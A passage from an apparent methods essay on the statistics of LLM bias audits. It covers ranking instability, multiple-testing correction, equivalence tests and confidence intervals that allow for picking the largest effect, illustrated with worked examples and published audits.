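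In this task, all 13 coefficients for the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 model round to 0.00, yet eight are significant. For the human respondents, five of the 13 are significant, with sizes from 0.09 to 0.27 points, but a coefficient of −0.09 for electricians compared with civil engineers is not. Ranking by the number of significant effects would therefore make this Qwen model look more biased than the people. The largest-significant score avoids that mistake because it keeps the size of the effect, but the human −0.09 still counts as zero, while a model effect less than a tenth as large can be counted.

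Sample size explains only part of the difference in precision. An effect that rounds to 0.00 can be significant only if its standard error is below about 0.0026 points, and the human standard error for electricians must be above 0.043, about 17 times as large. Collecting 93 times as many independent ratings would shrink the standard error by a factor of less than 10. The real gain is smaller because repeated answers to one description aren't independent evidence about other descriptions, which Weeber and colleagues allow for. The rest of the difference must come from the model's ratings varying much less than people's.

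Sample sizes also differ between models. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often failed to return a usable rating, so their coefficients are estimated from much less data. A ranking by the largest significant coefficient would therefore apply a different size threshold to each model.

### How much rankings move in practice

Some instability would remain even with a better score. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how often eight models endorse 200 stereotypes under 401 prompt templates. Its score is an average that applies no significance threshold and does not select the largest value, so changes in it come from the audit's design and from chance in the models' answers.

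They simulated repeat audits, each drawing 200 responses per model from the 360 templates whose answers they could compare. When each audit used a single template, two audits ranked 26.5% of model pairs in opposite orders. When they spread the same 200 responses at random over all the templates and statements, the figure fell to 6.7%, and the average difference between a model's scores in two audits fell from 14.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Balancing the sample across types of prompt made little further difference. On a fixed budget, using varied prompts evidently gives much more stable rankings than asking many questions in one format.

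The order of the models depended on the type of task, even when the statements stayed the same. Gan and colleagues presented all 200 statements in four formats modelled on existing benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. For five of those nine pairs, the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in one format and entirely below it in another, so chance is unlikely to explain these reversals. Which model in these pairs was more biased depended on the format, so more data would not produce a single correct order.

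Rewording had a smaller effect. The ranking stayed mostly the same across five equivalent versions of a question, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved between third and sixth place and DeepSeek V3 between fourth and seventh. Repeating an identical call three times changed the answer on 6.3% of items, while using three different wordings changed it on 10.5%. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be random variation between runs.

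A model's score also depends on which questions are used. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, tested two Qwen models on a benchmark of 1,998 questions about images and had another model rate the bias in each answer from 1 to 100. The full benchmark gave average scores of 3.80 and 3.18, a gap of 0.62. Across five selections of about an eighth of the questions, the scores of the unchanged models had standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.71. Both exceed the gap between the models, though they are only descriptive because the selections overlap.

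### Testing the difference between two models

A direct comparison starts from one attribute in one task, which the auditor chooses before seeing the results. If b_A and b_B are the two models' signed coefficients for it, the test statistic is

z = (b_A − b_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·cov)

The last term is the covariance of the two errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, as in the invented audit. When both models rate the same profiles, some profiles may push both coefficients in the same direction, which makes the covariance positive. Subtracting it makes the comparison more precise, so it is a good idea to give every model identical prompts. An equivalent method puts both models' ratings into one regression and adds a term for the attribute multiplied by a dummy variable for model B. That term's coefficient is the difference between the two models' coefficients.

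Comparing only the sizes of the coefficients can hide a clear difference between models. If A's 1.30 and B's 0.95 concerned the same attribute but had opposite signs, the models would differ by 2.25 points, or 3.2 standard errors. If the signs agree, the difference is 0.35 points, with a 95% interval from −1.04 to 1.74. This interval understates the uncertainty if the auditor picked the two coefficients because they were the largest.

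The same test finds no significant difference between JEV and Luna in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, despite their apparent contrast. JEV's largest coefficient, 0.37, is for applicants from Africa. Luna's coefficient for the same group is 0.18, and the difference of 0.19 has a standard error of at least 0.24.

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two models are equally biased. To show that their bias is similar, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin in either direction. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) uses one to compare American and Chinese models, whose average bias scores were 0.03 and 0.02. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.84), and the equivalence test ruled out a difference larger than 0.1 (p = 0.044) but not one larger than 0.08 (p = 0.084). The conclusion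 therefore depends on the margin, which the auditor has to justify on practical grounds.

The data don't show a difference between models A and B, but they don't show that the two are equivalent within a margin of 1 point either (p = 0.18). If the true difference on one attribute were 0.35 points, an auditor would need about 32 times as many ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Confidence sets for ranks

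With many models, the auditor can turn pairwise differences into a range of possible ranks for each one. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a method for this. To find the possible ranks of one model among m, where rank 1 is the most biased, the auditor would

1. estimate the difference between this model and each of the others;
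2. compute confidence intervals wide enough to contain all of these differences at once with 95% probability;
3. count the models that are clearly more biased (call this number a) and those that are clearly less biased (b).

The model's rank then lies between a + 1 and m − b with at least 95% confidence. Models whose intervals include zero could rank above or below it, so they widen the range.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five American regions, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton ranks third with an estimate of 0.433. Linton (0.608) is clearly higher and Albany (0.331) is clearly lower. Gordon (0.443) and Jordan (0.413, with a large standard error) could each be above or below Trenton, so Trenton's rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

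Such ranges can be narrow. The method largely confirmed which countries do best and worst in the international PISA school tests. But in Seattle and the surrounding county, where a housing programme helped families move to the top third of 397 neighbourhoods, the method could not rule out that even the lowest-ranked neighbourhood belonged in the true top third. At most 30.2% of the 78,606 pairs of neighbourhoods differed significantly, before correcting for the number of comparisons.

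The interval for the difference between models A and B includes zero, so either could rank first, and the audit doesn't support ranking one above the other. For larger sets of models, the R package *csranks* (2024) calculates which ranks each model could hold.

The method works for any measure with valid confidence intervals for the differences between models, such as an average over all coefficients or a coefficient chosen in advance. The largest-significant score doesn't qualify because its errors are far from normal and it jumps when a coefficient crosses the significance threshold.

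### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for a maximum

The bootstrap fails for a maximum when the largest values are tied or nearly tied. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original with replacement, recalculating the result for each, and measuring the spread of the results. This works well for averages and regression coefficients, and *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* uses it for individual coefficients.

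If we ignore the significance requirement, the largest absolute estimate in an unbiased model with 20 coefficients averages 2.17 standard errors, all of it inflation. The bootstrap starts from estimates that already contain random error and adds a second round of error of the same size. The resampled coefficients therefore vary √2 times as much as the originals, and the largest of them averages √2 × 2.17 = 3.07 standard errors. The bootstrap would estimate the inflation as the difference between the two maxima, 0.90 standard errors, which is well under half of the true 2.17. In the invented audit, subtracting this estimate would still leave an unbiased model with an average score of 0.64 points.

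More data would not help, because the error and the bootstrap's estimate of it shrink in the same proportion. The problem is that a maximum has a kink where two values are equal. If μ₁ is clearly larger than μ₂, changing them by small amounts h₁ and h₂ changes the maximum by h₁. If they are equal, the maximum changes by the larger of h₁ and h₂. The bootstrap can't reproduce the second case because the two estimates are almost never equal, even if the true values are. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this result for experiments with two treatments, and shows that the ordinary bootstrap is valid when the true means differ.

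Bootstrapping the ranks directly has a similar flaw. Mogstad and colleagues consider many populations with identical true values, which all share first place. The bootstrap interval for one population includes rank 1 only if that population comes first in enough of the resampled datasets. As the number of populations grows, the luckiest one tends to be further ahead and stays ahead in most resamples, so the chance that a given population's interval includes its true rank falls towards zero. With only two populations the interval is correct, so checking a pair of models would not reveal the problem.

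Fang and Santos's *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) gives a corrected bootstrap that treats estimates as tied if they are within a certain distance of each other, then uses the largest resampled error among the tied ones. The distance must shrink as the data grow, but more slowly than the standard error, and in a single audit the analyst has to choose it. *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) gives another corrected bootstrap that is valid with or without ties. Both corrections address the maximum but don't remove the jump that the significance threshold adds to the score.

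## What multiple-testing correction repairs and what it leaves

An unbiased model in the invented audit gets a non-zero score 64% of the time, because each of its 20 coefficients has a 5% chance of reaching significance by luck. Multiple-testing correction makes each test stricter so that false positives stay rare across the set. It solves that problem fairly well, but it doesn't shrink the estimates that are still significant, and it makes real gaps harder to detect.

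### Two error rates

Suppose that an audit declares R coefficients significant, and that V of them are false positives, with a true effect of zero. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant findings:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

FDR = E(V/R), where V/R counts as 0 if R = 0

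*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate (FDR). If every true effect is zero, any finding is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate (FWER). Otherwise the FDR is no larger than the FWER, and often much smaller, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can be more lenient and find more real effects.

Controlling the FDR suits a list of gaps for engineers to investigate, because they can tolerate a few false leads. The largest-significant score keeps only one coefficient, so the score is wrong if that coefficient is a false positive. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FWER in a similar case, where researchers pick a single treatment from those that significantly beat the standard one.

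### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni procedure divides the significance level by the number of tests m. With 20 tests, a coefficient is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which corresponds to a z-value of about 3.02. Equivalently, the auditor can multiply each p-value by 20 and compare the result with 0.05. Model A's largest coefficient has a p-value of 0.0093, so its adjusted p-value is 20 × 0.0093 = 0.19. Model B's is 1, the maximum. Both models now score 0.

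Holm's procedure also controls the FWER but can find more effects than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If all standard errors are equal, replacing Bonferroni with Holm can't change the largest-significant score, because the largest coefficient has the smallest p-value, and both procedures compare that p-value with 0.05/m.

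Either procedure reduces an unbiased model's chance of a non-zero score from 64% to 5%. Two unbiased models both score zero in 90% of audits, up from 13%.

### Resampling methods that use the correlation

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the errors are correlated. In the extreme case, 20 perfectly correlated tests amount to one test and need no correction. Westfall and Young's resampling method, from a 1993 book, takes the correlation from the data. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor would

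1. shuffle the identity labels among the versions of each case, which makes no difference if the model ignores identity;
2. recompute all the z-values and record the largest absolute one;
3. repeat this several thousand times;
4. take the share of shuffles whose largest z-value is at least as large as the observed one.

That share is the adjusted p-value of the largest coefficient. For the second-largest, the auditor leaves out the largest and uses the maximum of the rest, and so on down the list.

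Romano and Wolf developed a related method that uses bootstrap samples instead of shuffles. It subtracts the original estimate from each resampled one, leaving only random error. This avoids the bootstrap's problem with a maximum, because the test depends only on how large the errors can get.

If the errors are independent, an exact calculation lowers A's adjusted p-value from 0.19 to 0.17. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted p-value would be 0.11 and the threshold would fall from 3.02 to about 2.9 standard errors, but A would still score 0.

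Resampled p-values contain random error. Young and Matthews originally used 10,000 random patterns for each individual test, and one Holm-adjusted p-value changed from 0.064 to 0.044 between interim runs on the same data. They switched to 200,000 patterns.

### Procedures that control the false discovery rate

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/m) × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the target false discovery rate (FDR). It declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

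Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Nine of 15 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction keeps three of them, for allergic reactions and two kinds of bleeding. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for deaths in hospital. It is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.013, so the reduction in deaths becomes a fourth finding.

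With this procedure, whether a coefficient counts as significant depends on the other coefficients' p-values. Model A's p-value of 0.0093 misses the first threshold of 0.0025, but it would qualify if, for example, four of A's p-values were at or below 0.01. Unless A has several gaps with p-values this small, it scores 0 here too.

The original proof assumes independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends it to certain positively dependent tests, including comparisons of many treatments with one control. Audits that compare many groups with one reference have the same structure, but they usually use two-sided tests, and the paper's result for normally distributed estimates covers only one-sided tests. For any other kind of dependence, the paper's correction divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 20 tests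 that sum is 3.6, so a lone finding needs a p-value below 0.0007, which is stricter than Bonferroni.

Tests are often dependent in audits of combined attributes. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag groups for which a model performs differently, but its guarantee assumes that the groups don't overlap. An audit that tests both women and Black women doesn't meet that assumption.

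### The size of what survives

A stricter threshold admits fewer false positives, but estimates need larger errors away from zero to pass it. For a true effect of one standard error and a threshold of 3.02, the power in the significance filter formula is 0.0216 and the numerator is 0.0732. Significant estimates therefore average 3.4 times the true effect, compared with 2.5 times at the ordinary threshold.

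| True effect (points) | Significant without correction | Exaggeration ratio | Significant after Bonferroni | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.5 | 2% | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 1.4 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.1 | 49% | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 1.0 | 84% | 1.1 |

Correction raises the smallest possible non-zero score in the invented audit from 0.98 to 1.51 points. An unbiased model then rarely gets a non-zero score, but when it does, the score averages about 1.7 points instead of 1.2.

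Correction can also make rankings less stable. Suppose two models each have one true gap of 1.5 points and no other bias. Bonferroni raises the chance that one scores zero and the other doesn't from 11% to 50%, because each model's gap then has roughly even odds of reaching significance.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large audit with strict multiple-testing correction. The researchers looked for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its written reasoning. One language model proposed attributes, and another rewrote each job, loan or university application in two versions that differed in the attribute. The audited model accepted or rejected each version, and the researchers tested whether more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other.

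Bonferroni correction for the 30 to 190 attributes tested on each model lowered the significance level to between 0.0003 and 0.0016. To save computation, the results were checked several times as data came in, using an O'Brien-Fleming rule, which requires stronger evidence at early checks. The required z-value is the final threshold divided by the square root of the share of data used so far, so with a quarter of the data it is twice the final threshold. Attributes that had little chance of reaching significance were also dropped. Together these rules saved about a third of the computation.

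Across seven models and three tasks, the audit found 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minority groups. If each of the 21 combinations of model and task has a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive, we would expect false positives in only about one combination, so chance can't explain most of the 52 effects.

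Arcuschin and colleagues describe the effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline detections. That is a good reason to think they missed some effects, but leaving out borderline detections makes the average estimate of the remaining effects too high. Early stopping inflates the estimates further because a test is more likely to stop when its estimate happens to be high.

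The inflation should be small for the clearest effects, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point preference for minority loan applicants, which has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. It matters more for effects that barely reached significance. The researchers calculated that the audit typically needed a true effect of 4 to 5 points for 80% power, which is more than the average effect it found. That calculation assumes that 20% of decisions differ between the two versions, but the observed share was 5% to 20%, and the test is more sensitive when the share is lower.

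Statistical significance can be a poor guide to effect size, as a follow-up experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues shows. They regenerated the résumés for nine attributes three times and tested Gemma 3 12B on the full set of about 1,336 each time. Four attributes that had been significant in the main study changed acceptance rates by 0.2 to 2.6 points, with an average of 1.6. Five that had not been significant changed them by 0.9 to 3.1 points, with an average of 2.0. The first four had been significant in models other than Gemma 3 12B, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the original estimates were inflated.

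Correction also can't remove a systematic flaw in the design. In the smaller of their two studies, Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other identities slightly higher than that of White men when only a name signalled identity. The difference came almost entirely from one of the two White male names, averaging 0.133 points in comparisons with Greg Baker and 0.010 in comparisons with Todd Walsh. The largest of the seven differences was not significant after Holm correction (p = 0.10), but it might have been in a larger audit with the same names, and readers would then have mistaken it for a racial effect.

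### Which tests belong to the family

Every correction depends on which tests are included in the family, and that choice can change the result. The table applies Bonferroni to Model A's largest coefficient under four definitions of the family.

| Family | Number of tests | Adjusted p-value | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes in one task | 5 | 0.047 | 1.30 |
| All attributes and tasks for Model A | 20 | 0.19 | 0 |
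| Both models | 40 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Model A, with three wordings of every prompt | 60 | 0.56 | 0 |

The family should include every coefficient that could have become the reported number. Model A's score is the largest of 20, so correcting for only the five in one task is too lenient. With that correction, an unbiased model would still have an 18% chance of a non-zero score across the four tasks. If the auditor tries three wordings and reports the worst result, the family should include all 60 coefficients. If the auditor reports the most biased model on a leaderboard, it should also include the coefficients of all the other models.

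Published audits often correct over smaller families of tests. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of library reference services, corrects for nine comparisons (three language models by three statistical classifiers) within each setting and demographic characteristic. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg in separate batches that never mix unrelated attributes. Both choices are reasonable for drawing a separate conclusion about each attribute, but not for taking a maximum across attributes.

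Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, asked models how urgently emergency patients needed care, varying the patients' sex and race. They corrected for the 11 combinations of model and prompting style by multiplying the p-values by 10, but they did not correct for the three tests within each combination (sex, race and the two together), so the full family had 33 tests.

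The paper's most striking result is that GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. The test for sex and race together clearly showed that at least some of the 12 groups differ. But the gap of 0.66 levels is the largest among the 66 possible pairs of groups, and the correction doesn't adjust its size.

Separate families are less of a problem for the FDR. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR in each of several families also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and don't consist only of true zeros. An unbiased model fails the second condition, because all of its coefficients are true zeros.

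A correction also needs valid p-values and cannot repair invalid ones. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), which tests detectors of faked audio for gender bias, applies Benjamini-Hochberg to 288 tests within each fairness metric. It calculates each p-value as the share of bootstrap samples in which the gap is exactly zero. With realistic sample sizes, a gap is rarely exactly zero even if the detector is fair, so these p-values will be close to zero almost regardless of whether the detector is biased.

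The larger study by Young and Matthews shows how much the choice of family can affect which differences survive correction. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, with configurations differing in settings such as whether step-by-step reasoning was on. The models judged the six acute-pain cases from the smaller study, and most also judged 50 cases written by a clinician. Young and Matthews applied Holm correction separately to each family of seven comparisons with the White male patient, where a family covered one configuration, one outcome and one way of signalling identity. Six differences survived, all favouring Black patients. None survived when they applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 1,386 comparisons together.

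Chance could explain the six survivors. All came from the 50 clinician-written cases, which had 102 families of seven comparisons. If no model were biased, up to about five of those families would still contain a false positive, and the six survivors came from five families. But all six favoured Black patients, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. When the prompt stated race, Black patients also received slightly higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations. However, the comparisons share the same reference answers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

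Almost half of the 1,386 comparisons could never have survived correction, so the fact that none did is also less impressive than it sounds. The test randomly flips the sign of each case's difference. With six cases, there are only 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, even if every case shows the same large gap. The 672 comparisons on those six cases still made the correction stricter for the other 714.

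### Real gaps in small groups

Critics of strict correction object that it can hide real harm, especially to small groups, and the invented audit supports this. Correction lowers the chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap from 85% to 49%. For a group with a quarter as many ratings, the standard error doubles to 1.0 point, and correction lowers the chance from 32% to 6%.

Often, however, the group is too small for any test to be informative. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content moderation system's errors by language. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items with no identifiable language (17%, 95% interval 5% to 45%) and 4 of 46 safe English items (9%). None of the study's six comparisons between language groups was significant even before Holm correction, so the correction did not remove any significant results.

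The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a fairness test that adapts to group size. The test is meant to replace fixed cut-offs on estimated gaps, which don't account for how noisy the estimates are in small intersectional groups.

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor creates the data and can usually collect more for the groups that need it. Keeping 80% power after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests takes about 1.9 times as many ratings as an uncorrected test. This is often affordable. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 responses, and those from paid services cost them less than $15. The extra ratings should come from new cases, not repeats of the same prompts. An auditor who is mainly worried about one group can also name that comparison in advance and test it separately at the ordinary threshold.

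### Equivalence tests for claims of no bias

After correction, more coefficients fail to reach significance, and readers can easily take that as evidence of fairness. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned contrasts survived correction, for example, but that alone doesn't show that the true effects were small. Equivalence tests, which the previous section applied to the difference between two models, can also show that a single effect is close to zero. With a margin of M, the auditor runs two one-sided tests:

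1. Is the true effect significantly above −M?
2. Is it significantly below +M?

If both tests pass at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero within the margin. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and +M.

Model B's largest coefficient is 0.95 points, and its 90% interval extends up to 0.95 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.77. All of B's other intervals end closer to zero, so B passes on every coefficient for any margin above 1.77. The auditor can state with 95% confidence that none of B's true gaps is larger than 1.77 points. This statement needs no multiple-testing correction, because it can be wrong only if the interval for B's largest true gap does not contain that gap. The corresponding limit for A is 2.12 points, and these two limits are much more informative than two scores of 0.

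Passing on all 20 coefficients requires precise data. In the invented audit, an unbiased model would pass 69% of the time if the margin were 2 points, but almost never if it were 1 point. Four times as many ratings would raise its chance of passing at 1 point to the same 69%.

Young and Matthews set a margin of one point for pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, half the change that an earlier study of chronic pain found clinically important. All 574 differences passed. One point is a generous margin for a bias audit, so they also tried smaller ones. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences passed at 0.25 points, which is strong evidence that any effect on these ratings is small. The largest difference on those cases, one of the six that favoured Black patients, was 0.17 points.

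The evidence on opioids is weaker. With a margin of 10 percentage points, 9 of 238 differences in whether the model offered an opioid failed, as did 16 of 238 differences in whether it chose the high dose. With a margin of 5 points, only 170 of the differences in offering an opioid and 118 of the differences in dose passed. Some of the passes are also weak evidence, because 9 of the 17 configurations offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, and harder cases might show differences.

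The lack of a margin makes other results harder to interpret. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as school counsellors and answer questions about 900 short descriptions of students, such as whether a student belonged in an honours class, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each description appeared with 14 demographic labels and once with just "a student", giving 243,000 responses. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate, 111 of 756 average differences from the unlabelled student were significant, and only about six of these should be false positives.

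Models relied on the labels most when they had little other information about the student. The average absolute difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. In graduation planning, when the description contained little beyond the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 above.

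Adamczyk and colleagues call GPT-5.2 the least biased model. Only one of its 14 group averages, the one for working-class students, differed significantly from zero. They also report that its differences were very small, which is better evidence than the count. But they set no margin, so the 13 non-significant results don't show how large a gap the data could rule out. Each average also covers six counselling contexts and all levels of detail, so a preference in one context could cancel a penalty in another. An equivalence test for each context, with a margin fixed in advance, would show whether GPT-5.2 treats these students alike.

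## Confidence intervals that allow for having picked the largest effect

Multiple-testing correction determines which coefficients count as significant, but readers also need to know how large the bias might be. The ordinary 95% interval for Model A's largest coefficient is 1.30 ± 0.98, or 0.32 to 2.28 points. Such an interval contains the true value 95% of the time only if the auditor chose the coefficient before seeing the results. An unbiased model's true coefficients are all zero, but a significant coefficient's ordinary interval always excludes zero. So whenever an unbiased model gets a non-zero score, the interval around that score is wrong.

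Selective inference refers to methods whose intervals and tests stay valid even when the analyst used the same data to choose which effect to report. These methods differ in what they guarantee and how much precision they lose.

### Which true value the interval should contain

Suppose Model A's largest estimate is 1.30 points, for women in lending, where the true gap is 0.4 points. Suppose also that the model's largest true gap is 1.0 points, for older applicants in hiring. The estimate is then 0.9 points above the true gap for women in lending, but only 0.3 points above the largest true gap. An interval from 0.8 to 1.8 would contain the largest true gap but not the true gap for women in lending.

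*Valuing Winners* separates these two errors and adds a third quantity called regret. In an audit, regret is the amount by which the selected coefficient's true effect falls short of the largest true effect. The three are linked by an identity:

error about the selected effect − error about the largest effect = regret

In the example, the regret is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. This matters to a developer who will fix only the problem that the audit names, because the overlooked gap is 0.6 points worse than the one it names.

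The best correction depends on which of these quantities the analyst cares about. *Valuing Winners* simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, 20,000 times per setting. When the treatments were equally good, methods that split the data gave the least biased estimates and the most reliable intervals. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate did best on every measure. The uncorrected choice had the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all, because it uses all the data to pick a treatment. Adjusting the estimate afterwards can't reduce regret, because the analyst has already chosen.

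The selected effect is the relevant quantity when an audit report names a group, but a leaderboard that ranks models by their worst behaviour needs the largest true effect, whichever group it concerns. Most of the methods below were designed for the selected effect, though some of their intervals cover both.

### Simultaneous intervals

The simplest approach is to widen all 20 intervals until they all contain their true values together with 95% probability. The auditor can then report any of them, because the guarantee holds for every choice at once. With independent errors, the Šidák formula gives each interval a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, which means 3.02 standard errors on either side. The intervals for the largest coefficients are

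Model A: 1.30 ± 1.51, or −0.21 to 2.81 points

Model B: 0.95 ± 1.51, or −0.56 to 2.46 points

Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost entirely. Unlike the scores of 1.30 and 0, the intervals are calculated the same way for both models, regardless of whether a coefficient was significant.

These intervals also cover the largest true effect. If every true value is within 1.51 points of its estimate, none of Model A's true gaps can exceed 2.81 points. The equivalence tests in the previous section gave a smaller upper limit of 2.12 points because they bound the largest gap only from above.

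Simultaneous intervals work with any selection rule, even an informal one such as choosing the result that looks most newsworthy. Berk and colleagues used the same idea in 2013 for regressions in which the analyst uses the data to choose which variables to include. The drawback is that these intervals are wider than ordinary ones, and they widen as the number of coefficients increases. With 100 coefficients instead of 20, the margin would grow from 1.51 to 1.74 points. Correlation between the errors would narrow it slightly. The interval also stays centred on the estimate, even though selection has probably pushed that estimate up.

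The 95% coverage holds only across all audits, including those that give a score of zero. For an unbiased model, the interval around the largest coefficient excludes the true value, zero, in 5% of audits. The model gets a non-zero score in 64% of audits, which include all of that 5%. If auditors publish only non-zero scores, 5/64 = 7.8% of the published intervals for unbiased models will be wrong.

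### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional inference deals with this by considering only the hypothetical repeats of the audit in which the same coefficient would have been selected. If the only selection step were the significance filter, those would be the repeats with a z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a true effect of θ standard errors, the probability that such a z-value is at least Model A's 2.6 is

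U(θ) = Q(2.6 − θ) / [Q(1.96 − θ) + Q(1.96 + θ)]

where Q is again the area under the normal curve to the right of a point. The 95% interval runs from the θ that makes U equal to 0.025 to the θ that makes it 0.975. These values are −0.35 and 4.47 standard errors, so the interval is −0.17 to 2.23 points. Compared with the ordinary interval, its lower end moves down by half a point and its upper end hardly moves.

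The p-value for a true effect of zero changes in the same way. Without bias, 5% of z-values pass the filter and 0.93% are at least as extreme as Model A's, so the conditional p-value is 0.0093/0.05 = 0.19. The Bonferroni correction also gave 0.19, but only because the number of coefficients, 20, happens to equal 1/0.05.

Conditioning only on the significance filter corrects too little when several coefficients are significant, because the auditor reports the largest of them. Among unbiased models with a non-zero score, 41% have more than one significant coefficient. If the errors are independent, the auditor can correct for this by holding the other 19 estimates fixed and conditioning on the largest estimate exceeding both 0.98 points and the second-largest. The second-largest estimate's z-value then replaces 1.96 in the formula whenever it is higher.

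Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) developed this method in *Inference on Winners* for cases where someone has picked the best of several options, building on earlier work by Fithian, Sun and Taylor and by Jason Lee and colleagues. If the errors are correlated, the method first subtracts from each competing estimate the part that is correlated with the winning estimate. A significance threshold counts as one more competing estimate, fixed at 1.96 standard errors. Their main results cover selection in one direction, such as picking the largest gain, and a companion paper covers selection by absolute value.

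The width depends heavily on the direction, as the table below shows for Model A. The invented audit doesn't specify the second-largest coefficient, so the table covers several possible values. The last column applies if, for example, the auditor had decided to count only penalties and 1.30 was the largest penalty.

| Second-largest coefficient | p-value, either direction counts | 95% interval, either direction counts | 95% interval, one direction counts |
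|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.98 | 0.19 | −0.17 to 2.23 | −1.66 to 2.23 |
| 1.10 | 0.34 | −0.23 to 2.17 | −3.4 to 2.17 |
| 1.20 | 0.57 | −0.27 to 2.03 | −7.9 to 2.03 |
| 1.29 | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.96 | −91 to 0.96 |

An interval that reaches down to −91 on a scale from 0 to 100 is useless. Such an interval arises when the largest estimate barely exceeds the runner-up, because a small lead is compatible with a huge range of true effects. If the true effect were −10 points, its estimate would almost never be the largest, and when it was, it would lead by very little. The same is true of −50 points. A small lead therefore suggests that the true effect is small or negative, but doesn't show how negative. The same thing happens when an estimate is just above the significance threshold. If only penalties count and the only significant estimate is 1.00 point, the interval runs from about −45 to 1.13.

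The largest-significant score prevents these extreme intervals by using absolute values. A true effect of −50 points would have produced a coefficient near −50 and a score of about 50. Since that didn't happen, the calculation can rule out such effects. Software that also conditions on the sign of the selected coefficient brings the extreme intervals back, so an auditor who uses the absolute value should avoid it.

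In the last row of the table, the whole interval lies below the estimate of 1.30. The interval is this low because the estimate was the largest by only a narrow margin, which is what a small true effect would produce after selection.

### When a conditional guarantee is worth its price

Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional intervals by default, meaning intervals that are right 95% of the time, averaged over all the options that might have won. They would require a conditional guarantee only for a specific reason, such as when nobody would publish the results unless something was significant. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, put more weight on the conditional guarantee. They point out that it implies the unconditional one, while an unconditional method can be wrong much more than 5% of the time for the option that actually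 won.

In a bias audit, the choice of interval depends on whether the claim names a group. A conditional interval suits a claim such as "Model A rates older applicants 1.3 points lower in hiring", because older applicants have an interest in the interval being right when theirs is the group reported. A leaderboard that tracks each model's score without naming a group can use an unconditional interval, provided that it also publishes the zeros.

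### Hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues designed hybrid intervals to avoid the extreme widths of the conditional method. For Model A, the auditor would

1. compute a simultaneous interval at the 99.5% level, which is 1.30 ± 1.83 points;
2. repeat the conditional calculation, counting only the repeats in which the estimate lands within 1.83 points of the true effect;
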